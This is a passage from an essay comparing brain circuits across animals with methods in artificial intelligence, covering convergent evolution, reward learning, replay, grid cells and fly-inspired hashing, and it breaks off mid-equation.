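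### What systems without a copied brain can do

AI models have become very capable. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out by trying things. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at the time scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. These games are a reasonable test of coping with unfamiliar problems, which is part of general intelligence.

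The same model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Open-ended research is still harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

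Little in the published design of language models comes from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* credits neuroscience with the idea of storing information in the strengths of connections, and with inspiring several techniques, including reinforcement learning. But it describes transformers as strikingly unlike brains. They have no internal activity that unfolds over time, and they keep track of word order by attaching a position label to each word. Their central operation would also be awkward for neurons. To work out how strongly word $i$ should draw on word $j$, a transformer computes a score:

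$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

The vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the network's current activity for the two words, and training sets the weights in $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Most network operations multiply activity by weights, but attention also multiplies one set of activities by another. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* notes that back-propagation wasn't directly based on neuroscience either. Companies publish few details of their newest models, so outsiders can't rule out that these models borrow other ideas from neuroscience.

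### Every learner needs a bias

Sutton wants engineers to build in as little as possible, but a learner with no bias wouldn't learn anything. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorems for learning make this precise. Suppose a learner has to sort objects into two classes using three yes-or-no features. There are $2^3=8$ possible objects, and $2^8=256$ ways to assign them to the classes. The learner sees the correct classes for six objects and has to guess the other two.

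Only four of the 256 assignments agree with what it has seen, one for each way of classifying the remaining two objects. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both objects right under one assignment, one right under two, and neither right under the last. On average it gets half of them right, which is no better than tossing a coin. The same holds for any number of objects and any learner $A$:

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\text{error}(A,f)=\frac{1}{2}$$

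Here $F$ is the set of all possible assignments, and the error is the fraction of unseen objects that the learner gets wrong. If a learner does better than chance on some problems, it must do worse than chance on others. So even a machine that had to discover three-dimensional space for itself would need a bias towards some conclusions over others. Someone who holds the primitives view can therefore argue that 600 million years of selection is a sensible place to look for one.

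But the theorem counts every possible assignment equally, and when there are many objects, nearly all assignments have no pattern. The real world has many patterns, and doing badly on problems that hardly ever arise does a learner little harm. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* suggests that learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles. For example, something you have seen is likely to turn up again, things are often made of other things, and things tend to be localised in time and space. These biases are weak because they leave most questions to the data, but they are useful almost everywhere. An engineer can also write them into a program without studying a connectome.

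Convolutional networks have a slightly stronger bias, a preference for local patterns. In his 2019 essay, Sutton praises modern vision networks for using little more than convolution and certain invariances, but he also argues against building in symmetries. He evidently accepts some built-in assumptions if they are general enough, although transformers later did well in vision with weaker assumptions.

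He also told Patel that nothing in current training methods makes a network generalise well. When one does, he said, it is because researchers kept trying designs until one worked. On this account, engineers have been supplying the bias through their own search.

The theorem doesn't show how strong a bias needs to be, which depends partly on how much data the learner gets. A weak bias may be enough when there is a lot of data, but when there is very little, a stronger one can help a great deal if it is right. A language model can train on far more text than anyone could read, while a zebra has to run almost immediately after birth. The general-learning view is therefore most convincing where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm.

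### Text written by evolved minds

Models trained on human text are awkward evidence for the claim that machines don't need what evolution produced. The defence of Moravec, that models picked up bodily knowledge from human writing, applies to reasoning too, because a model that learns to predict people's arguments may acquire some of their evolved ways of thinking second-hand. If Karpathy is right that language models are a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents, then evolution's products have already been useful to machines.

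The claim that the brain's history is unnecessary can mean that engineers don't have to study brains, and language models are good evidence for that. It can also mean that a machine could become generally intelligent without using anything that brains have produced. Language models can't show this, because they all depend on human data.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is better evidence for the second claim. It learned Go entirely by playing against itself and beat AlphaGo, an earlier program that had started from human games. Karpathy objects that Go is a simple, closed world compared with reality. Its rules are fixed and known, so a program can play enormous numbers of games in simulation.

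A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned its own model of each game without being told the rules. But Patel, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, noted that DeepMind had to train it separately for each game. Sutton replied that its designers had never tried to make one agent play them all. His reply is fair to the designers, but the second claim still has not been demonstrated outside a narrow range of tasks.

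Language models show that engineers can make a lot of progress without copying brains, but not that copying them would be useless. *The space of minds* (Karpathy, 2025) describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of possible intelligences. Karpathy suggests elsewhere that language models, which he calls ghosts, may be to animals what planes are to birds. But the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, so the history of flight is a poor argument for ignoring what evolved. A computation borrowed from an animal might still help a machine learn from fewer examples, or keep learning without forgetting. Testing this would require comparing otherwise identical systems with and without that computation.

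## Whether distantly related animals share the same computations

Comparing species is one way to decide which brain computations are worth copying. If very different animals use the same circuit, it has already worked in several bodies and ways of life, which is a reason to hope it would work in a machine. The strength of that reason depends on how the animals came to share the circuit.

A homologous circuit, inherited from a common ancestor, may have lasted only because it was hard to change. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same circuit independently, is better evidence that the problem requires that circuit. If it does, an engineer solving the same problem may need it too.

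Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a lineage has a 90% chance of evolving a certain circuit if the problem demands it, and a 10% chance if many other circuits would do. Three species that inherited the circuit from one ancestor count as a single success, so they favour the first hypothesis by 9 to 1. Three species that evolved it separately favour it by

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^3 = 729$$

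to 1. Real cases are weaker than this. Biologists notice matches more readily than they notice lineages that solved a problem differently. The lineages also aren't fully independent, because they nearly always start with similar neurons and similar genes.

### The basal ganglia of lampreys and mammals

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the forebrain that help an animal select its movements, are probably the best-documented case of inheritance. Sten Grillner's group at the Karolinska Institute has compared them in mammals and lampreys. The two lineages separated very early in vertebrate history, 500 or 560 million years ago according to different reviews by the group.

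In both animals, the output neurons of the basal ganglia are active even at rest. They inhibit the centres in the midbrain and brainstem that produce particular movements, such as swimming or turning the eyes. Neurons in the striatum, where signals enter the basal ganglia, are usually silent, because they have potassium channels that make them hard to activate. When enough input arrives from the cortex and thalamus, some of them fire and inhibit the output neurons, which frees a motor centre to act. A minimal version of this is

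$$o=\max(0,\;o_0-s),\qquad m=\max(0,\;e-w\,o)$$

Here $s$ is the activity of the striatal neurons, $o$ is the activity of the output neurons and $o_0$ is their resting activity. The motor centre's activity is $m$, $e$ is the excitation it receives, and $w$ is the strength of the inhibition. At rest $s$ is zero, and $m$ stays at zero as long as $w\,o_0$ is larger than $e$. Once $s$ reaches $o_0$, the inhibition is gone and $m$ rises to $e$.

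Other striatal neurons have the opposite effect, through an extra inhibitory step. Dopamine excites the neurons that release movement and inhibits the ones that prevent it, so a burst of dopamine makes the animal more likely to act. Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action*, list the features that lampreys and mammals share, including the connections, transmitters, dopamine receptors and types of ion channel. There are some differences. *The Dopamine D2 Receptor Gene in Lamprey, Its Expression in the Striatum* notes that two parts of the basal ganglia that are separate in mammals are intermingled in lampreys and birds. But so many details match that they are very unlikely to have evolved separately. Sharks also seem to have inherited the same structures, according to Rodríguez-Moldes, Sueiro and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization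 of the tyrosine-hydroxylase immunoreactive components of the basal subpallium in sharks*.

Some evidence suggests that the design lasted because it is useful. Lampreys do little more than swim, steer, forage and control their posture, whereas mammals use nearly the same circuit to select from a far larger set of movements. Parts of the rodent striatum also receive input from areas involved in cognition and emotion, so the circuit may help select more than movements.

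Breathing is a similar case. Lampreys move water over gills and mammals draw air into lungs, but very similar groups of brainstem neurons produce the rhythm in both, according to *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* (Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner, 2022). This counts against the stronger forms of the embodied view, since the circuit kept working after lungs replaced gills.

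Lampreys and mammals clearly share a gate, but the equations describe only how a movement is released, not how the brain chooses which one to release. That choice depends on what sets $s$. Striatal neurons may compete by inhibiting their neighbours, but Frost-Nylén and colleagues point out that this inhibition reaches only about 150 micrometres. In a mouse, that could affect the choice between movements of one limb, but not the choice between moving a leg and moving the tongue. An engineer can write a gate in one line of code, and would learn more from how the brain chooses a movement, which is still unclear.

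### Bird and mammal forebrains

In both birds and mammals, sensory information passes through three kinds of excitatory neuron in the *pallium*, the upper part of the forebrain. One kind receives signals from the thalamus, another combines them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. Birds have this circuit even though their pallium consists mostly of clusters of neurons and lacks the six-layered neocortex that is part of the mammalian pallium. In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten noticed the similarity and proposed that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor.

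Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), tested this by studying how embryos build the circuit. They gave developing chicks, geckos and mice a chemical that labels cells as they form, then looked at where the cells from each stage ended up. The neurons that receive thalamic signals form first in the chick's main sensory region, but in the mouse neocortex other neurons form before them. The chick's region also grows from a part of the embryonic brain that in mammals produces mostly the amygdala and olfactory cortex.

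Birds have a second sensory region, the hyperpallium, which does grow from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex. But hyperpallium neurons that form at the same stage end up in all three positions in the circuit, which doesn't happen in mice. In geckos, one circuit develops in roughly the mouse's order and another in the chick's, although this finding comes from only two or three embryos at each stage.

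The team also compared gene activity in more than 3,000 early-forming neurons each from chicks and mice. The inhibitory neurons were very similar in the two species. The excitatory neurons fell into six groups, and in four of them more than 85% of the cells came from one species. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports a similar contrast, except that excitatory neurons around the hippocampus are also conserved. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control gene activity. It found that one group of excitatory neurons in birds still resembles neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex.

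Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately. They assume that an inherited circuit would keep developing in the same way, as they had found in the cerebellum, and they accept that they can't rule out homology. The common ancestor might already have had the circuit, with only its development changing later, but nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compared the two forebrains to the wings of birds and bats. Those wings are also both modified versions of the same ancestral forelimb. Birds and mammals likewise inherited a pallium and inhibitory neurons, so only the arrangement of the excitatory neurons is a good candidate for convergence.

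Nearly every artificial network already receives signals, combines them and passes on the result, so it is hard to say what an engineer should copy from that arrangement. Bosman and Aboitiz suggest that the interplay of excitation and inhibition produces rhythms that coordinate groups of neurons, and that the advantages of these rhythms led different lineages to evolve towards the same circuit. If so, the rhythms might be worth copying. But other researchers think the rhythms are only a sign that excitation and inhibition are interacting, and do no computing themselves.

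The abilities of birds don't settle this either. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* argues that since some birds make tools, handle abstract numbers and anticipate the future, their brains must perform similar operations to those of mammals. But similar abilities can come from different operations, just as a chess program and a grandmaster can find the same move by very different methods.

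### Heading circuits in flies, fish and mammals

The ring attractor is a better example of a shared algorithm, because researchers can state it precisely and check its predictions in each animal. In 1984, James Ranck discovered head-direction cells in rats, which respond to direction much as the fly's compass neurons do. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that these cells form a ring attractor. About 20 years later, researchers first watched a bump of activity move around a ring in the fly's brain, which was a success for the theory because it had not been based on the fly.

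In mammals, the cells aren't laid out in a visible ring, and the evidence is less direct. A ring attractor should keep a single bump even without sensory input, so cells with similar preferred directions should remain active together. In 2015, Adrien Peyrache and colleagues confirmed this in sleeping mice, whose heads were not turning. In 2023, Luigi Petrucco and colleagues reported a heading circuit in young zebrafish. As a fish makes swimming movements to the left or right, a bump moves around roughly 100 neurons in its hindbrain.

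The zebrafish neurons are inhibitory, while the fly's compass neurons excite one another. The equation for the fly's compass can cover both cases. In that equation, the connection between two neurons has the strength

$$J_I+J_E\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k)$$

when the animal isn't turning. If the broad inhibition $J_I$ is stronger than $J_E$, every connection is inhibitory. Neurons with similar preferred directions simply inhibit each other less than the rest do, and the constant background input keeps them active. The fly and the fish can therefore use the same algorithm with different wiring.

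This is good but inconclusive evidence for convergence. Fish and mammals may have inherited their compass from an early vertebrate, so counting them as one case is safer. Nobody knows whether the last common ancestor of flies and vertebrates, probably a small worm, could track its heading.

Another reason the same solution would keep appearing is that directions form a circle, and a network of neurons can remember one without drifting only if its stable states also form a circle. This explanation depends on the network being made of neurons, since a programmer can store the angle as a number. All animal brains are made of neurons, so convergence among animals can't show whether a problem requires a particular solution in general or only when neurons have to solve it. Artificial networks are a partial check, and researchers have used them to study both grid cells, which are part of the mammalian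 navigation system, and how flies encode smells.

### Learning centres in octopuses and insects

Octopuses and insects both have a learning centre in which signals spread out to many small neurons and then converge on far fewer large ones. In the octopus's vertical lobe, about 1.8 million incoming fibres contact some 25 million small neurons, which connect to about 65,000 large ones. On each side of the fly's brain, about 150 neurons carry smell signals to the mushroom body, where they connect to roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells, which connect to 34 output neurons. At the first step, the number of neurons increases about 14-fold in the octopus and 13-fold in the fly.

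An expansion like this can help an animal learn. If similar smells activate mostly different Kenyon cells, the fly can learn to avoid one smell without avoiding the other. Learning then only requires changing the connections between the active cells and the neurons that control approach or avoidance.

The details differ in ways that matter for identifying the algorithm. A typical Kenyon cell combines signals from about half a dozen inputs. Flavie Bidel, Yaron Meirovitch and colleagues mapped part of the octopus's vertical lobe in 2023 and found that nearly 90% of its cells are small neurons that each receive only one incoming fibre. These cells can't mix signals as Kenyon cells do, although a rarer type can. Learning also changes different connections, mainly those leaving the Kenyon cells in the fly and those arriving at the small neurons in the octopus. Tal Shomrat and colleagues found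 in 2011 that in cuttlefish, fairly close relatives of octopuses, learning instead changes the connections leaving the small neurons.

The layout therefore seems to have evolved more than once, but an engineer can't tell from it how the learning works, since even two cephalopods that inherited the same layout can use it differently.

### Two disputes about common origins

In 2013, Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth argued in *Science* that the basal ganglia of vertebrates and the central complex, the part of the insect brain that contains the fly's compass, both descend from a circuit in the common ancestor of insects and vertebrates. They noted that both structures help an animal select and maintain actions, both rely on dopamine and inhibitory neurons, and related genes guide their development.

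Related genes are not enough to show that the central complex and the basal ganglia evolved from the same structure, because lineages can reuse inherited genes to build new structures. For example, related genes guide the development of eyes in flies and mice, but few biologists think that their common ancestor had anything like either eye. Many animals with simple brains also have no obvious equivalent of the central complex or the basal ganglia, so on Strausfeld and Hirth's account many lineages must have lost or greatly simplified theirs. The best-understood function of the central complex is keeping track of direction, which is not what the basal ganglia are known for.

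If Strausfeld and Hirth are right, a way of selecting actions has lasted more than 500 million years in very different bodies, which would support the primitives view. But it would have evolved once instead of twice, so the similarity would be weaker evidence that selecting actions requires this solution.

The other dispute is about whether comb jellies evolved neurons independently. In 2014, Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued that they did, partly because comb jellies lack many of the genes that other animals use to make and detect neurotransmitters. In 2023, Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues found that some neurons in a young comb jelly are fused into a continuous net, with no synapses between them. The case for two origins also depends on whether comb jellies branched off before sponges. Darrin Schultz and colleagues found evidence that they did in 2023 by comparing how genes are arranged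 on chromosomes, but in 2025 Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King found more support for sponges branching off first.

If nervous systems evolved twice, both times they evolved from ion channels and other machinery that cells already had. A second origin would be good evidence that large, mobile bodies need fast signals between cells, but it would provide very little evidence about what to compute with those signals.

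### Five computational architectures

Animals may also share a type of control flow, which is a coarser similarity than a shared circuit. Control flow means the routes that information takes through a nervous system and what determines those routes. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) propose five types of control flow, each of which made new kinds of learning or thinking possible.

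| Architecture | Example | How information flows | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra | Local links between sensors and muscles, with no brain | Habituation and simple associations |
| Centralised | Flatworm | Mostly one way, through a brain that coordinates the body | Combining several senses, learning that depends on context |
| Recurrent | Insects | In loops, so that later stages influence earlier ones | Working memory, linking events separated in time, selective attention |
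| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses | Through several loops that run in parallel and interact | Predictions over different timescales, reusing one representation for several purposes |
| Reflective | Humans | Along routes that the system can represent and change | Revising its own methods, efficient use of symbolic language |

Barron and colleagues think each change originally spread because it saved resources, and that the new abilities came later. Recurrence is the clearest example. Ten passes through a loop of 1,000 neurons can perform the same computation as a ten-layer network of 10,000 neurons, provided all the layers have the same connections. The loop is slower but takes much less material and energy to build and run. Once an animal has loops, activity can keep circulating after a stimulus ends, and the animal's descendants can evolve working memory.

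This would explain how selection for saving energy could produce something widely useful, as the primitives view requires. Barron and colleagues admit that their explanations are speculative and show only how the changes could have happened. They also don't treat the list as a ranking. A nematode survives damage that would cripple an animal with a more complex brain, and a recurrent network needs more training than a centralised one before it is useful.

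At this level of description, engineers may not have much left to borrow. They have used recurrent networks for decades. Barron and colleagues took the term "reflection" from computer science, where it means a program's ability to inspect and change its own code, and note that ordinary computers already allow this. The five types could still help someone decide what to add to a machine, but they don't specify any circuit. Insects and octopuses, for instance, belong to different types even though their learning centres have a similar layout.

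### The search for canonical circuits

Many neuroscientists expect to find a small set of standard circuits that evolution has used repeatedly. Gardner reports that 90% of voters at a 2019 symposium on the question thought neural circuits and computations were likely to be conserved. But the voters were self-selected, and Gardner says the data to settle the matter don't exist yet. Animals clearly share molecules and types of neuron, and their nervous systems perform similar overall tasks, such as recognising patterns and making decisions. It is uncertain whether they also share the circuits and computations in between.

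One obstacle is that biologists have described many more circuits than they can explain. Gardner points to a handbook that covers the anatomy and connections of more than 100 small circuits but rarely describes what they compute. Researchers can identify some operations, including weighted sums, gates, competitions with a single winner, and activity that persists after its cause has gone, all of which engineers already use.

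There may also be no standard set. Gardner considers the possibility that any richly connected circuit can compute with a good enough learning rule, and that evolution put together whatever worked in each case. Animals would then share components without sharing principles. This would fit the general-learning view, because the learning rule would matter more than the circuit.

Comparisons between species have another limit that better wiring data wouldn't remove. Lampreys, flies, octopuses and crows all have to move, feed and avoid predators, so a circuit they share is only known to work on problems of that kind. Barron and colleagues mention that insects can learn simple abstract relationships, and some birds can handle numbers. These findings show that very different brains can do a little abstraction, but not that they use the same circuit for it, or that a gate for releasing movements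 would help a machine prove a theorem.

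## Brain computations in machines: copied, or found independently

The history of AI can help show whether a machine would need the circuits that animals share, which comparing species can't do. Engineers have copied some computations from brains, and artificial networks have developed others during training. In several cases, programmers invented a method before neuroscientists found something like it in animals.

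In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) claim that the major leaps in AI originated in neuroscience. They say that advances including artificial neurons, convolutional networks and the attention mechanism in transformers each began as a specific finding about the brain. The claim fits convolution well but attention poorly, and in reward learning, ideas have often moved from AI to neuroscience instead.

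### Edges and convolution

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to a line at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to a line at a particular angle anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells.

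The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned this into a program in 1980. His neocognitron alternated layers of pattern detectors with layers whose units responded if any of several neighbouring detectors did, so it could recognise a digit even if someone moved it slightly. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with back-propagation to read handwritten postcodes. Its basic operation is convolution:

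$$y_{ij}=\phi\left(\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,x_{i+a,\,j+b}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the brightness of each pixel, $y_{ij}$ is the response of the detector at position $(i,j)$, and $\phi$ is a simple function such as a threshold. The weights $w_{ab}$ form a small filter and are the same at every position. A 5-by-5 filter has 25 weights and fits in 576 positions on a 28-by-28 image. If each position had its own weights, there would be 14,400 of them.

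Cortex can't share weights, because each neuron has its own synapses. LeCun kept the cat's arrangement of local detectors and pooling, but added weight sharing and a learning rule that didn't come from Hubel and Wiesel's work. The combination became famous in 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

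Nobody had to copy the edge detectors themselves. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small patterns that could be added together to reproduce patches of nature photographs, using as few patterns as possible for each patch. Their program minimised

$$E=\sum_p\left[I(p)-\sum_i a_i\,b_i(p)\right]^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

where $I(p)$ is the brightness of pixel $p$, $b_i$ is a pattern and $a_i$ is how much of it the patch uses. The first term penalises a poor reproduction. The second, with strength $\lambda$, penalises using many patterns at once. The program settled on short bars and edges at particular positions and angles, much like the preferences of simple cells, although nothing in the equation mentions edges.

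AlexNet developed similar filters when it learned to name objects. Engineers had copied its layout from the cat, but the filters came from training. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) treats this as a striking case of a brain-like structure emerging deep inside a system that received feedback only on its final answers.

The layout is optional too. In 2020, Google researchers cut images into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. Trained on 1.3 million labelled images, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on 300 million images, it reached 88.6% accuracy on the ImageNet test, about one percentage point better than a large convolutional network. The transformer has a much weaker built-in preference for local patterns, but it can learn where that preference is useful if it has enough images.

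In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found that convolutional networks performed about as well as large vision transformers when given a comparable computing budget. Meta has since trained both designs with DINOv3, its 2025 method for learning from unlabelled images, and *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) compares the results. The arrangement derived from the cat's visual cortex therefore helps a network learn when images are scarce, but gives no clear advantage when there are hundreds of millions of them.

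The Transmitter also traces smaller parts of these networks to neuroscience, including dropout, which randomly silences units during training, much as synapses sometimes fail to transmit. But it says the attention mechanism resembles human attention only in name, because it doesn't select information according to expectations or intentions. Researchers introduced the mechanism in 2014 for machine translation, so that a program could look back at the relevant words of the original sentence. The attention mechanism is therefore a weak basis for crediting neuroscience with transformers.

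### Learning from surprising rewards

Suppose a learner's value function predicts that an amount $V(s)$ of reward is still to come in situation $s$. If the learner then receives a reward $r$ and enters situation $s'$, the *temporal-difference error* is

$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner adds $\alpha\delta$ to $V(s)$, where $\alpha$ is its learning rate. This extends Rescorla and Wagner's rule from whole trials to the moments within a trial, so a prediction can improve before the reward arrives.

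Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment and then gets juice worth 1. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9, the learning rate $\alpha$ be 0.5, and every prediction start at 0. On the first trial, only the juice produces an error, $1+0-0=1$, so the prediction during the wait rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from the light to the wait produces an error of $0.9\times0.5-0=0.45$, so the prediction at the light rises to 0.225.

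After many trials, the wait is worth 1 and the light is worth 0.9. The juice now causes no error, because $1+0-1=0$. The light still causes an error of $0.9\times0.9-0=0.81$, because the monkey can't tell when it will come on. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is $0+0-1=-1$.

Wolfram Schultz had recorded the same pattern from dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first, the neurons fired in bursts when juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal that preceded the juice instead, and if the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the temporal-difference error explains all three results.

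The algorithm was well established by then. Richard Sutton had published its general form in 1988, and in the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro used it to train a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best human players. Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed the method partly to model how animals learn in conditioning experiments, so they drew on a biological description of behaviour, not of a circuit. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program had used a similar idea, apparently without drawing on animal learning.

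This makes dopamine good evidence that evolution and engineers can arrive at the same learning rule, though the interpretation is not settled. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues reported dopamine signals in mice that better fit a different rule, in which an animal that receives a reward looks back for its likely causes.

Large models don't need temporal-difference learning either. Some methods for training language models with rewards use a learned value function, but in 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one that doesn't. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method rewards each according to how much better it is than the group's average. This replaces a learned prediction with extra attempts, which a computer can make more easily than a monkey can.

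In 2017, researchers at DeepMind improved the scores of game-playing programs by making them predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. One version uses many predictors that react differently to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and a predictor learns at rate $\alpha^+$ when the reward is better than expected and $\alpha^-$ when it is worse. Its prediction stops drifting when the two pulls balance:

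$$\alpha^+(10-V)=\alpha^-V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\frac{10\,\alpha^+}{\alpha^++\alpha^-}$$

With equal rates, $V$ is 5. If the predictor learns three times as fast from good surprises, $V$ is 7.5, and if it learns three times as fast from bad ones, $V$ is 2.5. Together, predictors with different rates describe the spread of the rewards. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues took this idea from AI and tested it against recordings from mice. They found that some dopamine neurons behaved like optimistic predictors and others like pessimistic ones.

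### Replaying old experiences

In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that place cells which had been active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept. Many neuroscientists think this replay helps the brain store new memories without overwriting older ones.

Long-Ji Lin had described a version of replay for reinforcement learning two years earlier, but replay became a standard tool in AI only after DeepMind's 2015 deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games from the screen. Consecutive moments of a game are very similar, so training on them in order can cause catastrophic forgetting. The network therefore kept its most recent million frames and trained on random samples of them. In Breakout, it scored about 317 with replay and about 10 without.

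The DeepMind team cited replay in the hippocampus as an inspiration, but its program left out much of what the hippocampus does. A rat's brain often replays a route in order and many times faster than the rat ran it, while the program replayed isolated moments chosen at random. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which also used replay, improved on the 2015 results by beating the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set.

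Replay isn't the only way to get varied experience. In 2016, instead of using replay, DeepMind had many copies of a program play at the same time, so that the network always learned from a mixture of situations. An animal has only one body and can't do this. Language models largely avoid the problem during pretraining because engineers shuffle the text beforehand. The problem returns when a model has to keep learning after its original training, so engineers often mix in old examples to prevent forgetting. Replay is therefore most likely to help continual learners of the kind Sutton wants to build.

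### Grid cells in trained networks

A rat can keep track of its position in the dark by adding up its own movements, an ability called path integration. In 2005, Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group in Norway found neurons that probably contribute to it. Each of these *grid cells* fires whenever the rat reaches a corner of an imaginary triangular grid that covers the floor. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) describes a hand-built network that uses the animal's speed and heading to track its position. The network's simulated neurons fire in similar grid patterns.

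Ten years later, two teams asked whether a network would develop such cells through training. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), trained networks on path integration and found units with repeating patterns. The patterns were often square, as the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) points out. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind got triangular ones. About a quarter of the units in one layer of their network resembled grid cells, and an agent that used these units was better at finding shortcuts through virtual mazes than agents without them.

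Banino's team trained its network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, and the grids appeared only when the team used dropout. In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete reported training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Most learned to track position, but only a small minority developed grid-like units. The grids depended heavily on the design of the simulated place cells, including details with little supporting evidence from real brains. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the modellers had built in the result they hoped to find.

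Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory had already predicted which networks would develop grids. If each simulated place cell has a peak of activity surrounded by a dip, patterns of one particular width contribute most to the target, so the network learns waves of that width. Because the units' activity can't be negative, the best combination is three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which makes a triangular grid. This explains well why the design choices matter, but it also implies that tracking position alone is not enough to produce grid cells.

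Later work has narrowed the disagreement. According to the 2026 review, a requirement to represent position efficiently can produce triangular grids without path integration, but the grids of different cells then point in different directions. Adding path integration lines them up, as in real animals. The review also notes that no trained network has yet been reported to track position as the hand-built models do, with cells that combine position and direction. A trained network can therefore have a code that resembles the brain's but calculate it differently.

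*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) shows that the emergence of grid cells can depend heavily on a network's settings. Its networks developed repeating patterns from every random start, but one change to the settings reduced the number of units that counted as grid cells from 58 to 3, and another left none. Place cells survived nearly all the changes, so they are a better example than grid cells of a code that learning to navigate tends to produce.

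Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, also found grid-like units in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. This is a reason to hope the grid code is useful outside navigation, though a unit can have a repeating pattern without the network depending on it. Engineers don't need the code for navigation, because they can store a position as two coordinates.

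### Search with a fly's sense of smell

An image search engine has to find the images most similar to a given one without comparing every pixel. A common solution is to give each image a short tag, called a hash, chosen so that similar images get similar tags. In 2017, Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha noticed that the fruit fly does something like this with smells.

Each of the fly's Kenyon cells adds up a few of about 50 incoming smell signals, apparently chosen almost at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5% of the 2,000 or so cells, and the remaining 100 are the smell's tag. Two unrelated smells would share only about $100\times100/2000=5$ of those cells by chance, while similar smells share many more.

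The usual method at the time multiplied each item by a dense table of random numbers to make a shorter list. The fly's method uses a table of mostly zeros, makes a longer list and keeps only the largest results. In tests on sets of images and word data, Dasgupta and colleagues found the fly's method more accurate for tags of the same length, especially short ones. The first step also took about a twentieth of the computation, because each cell samples few signals.

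This is a clear case of transfer, since the fly's circuit did not evolve to search for pictures of handwritten digits. But the fly's method was compared with one that learned nothing from the data, and later researchers got better results by replacing the fly's random connections with learned ones. Engineers had also already invented two of the three ingredients, namely tables of mostly zeros and tags based on the largest values. Large search systems now rely mainly on other methods, such as following links from each item to its neighbours. The fly contributed a good combination of simple steps, which engineers could use without copying any individual connection.

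### Controllers modelled on a worm

The worm *C. elegans* has inspired several small networks, which Liu, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *From small brains to smart machines*, review. The best known is a 2020 controller by Mathias Lechner and colleagues that keeps a car in its lane using 19 neurons and 253 connections. The controller borrows the worm's sparse wiring and its division into layers that lead from sensing to movement. Its neurons follow an equation of this type:

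$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\left(\frac{1}{\tau}+f\right)x+f A$$

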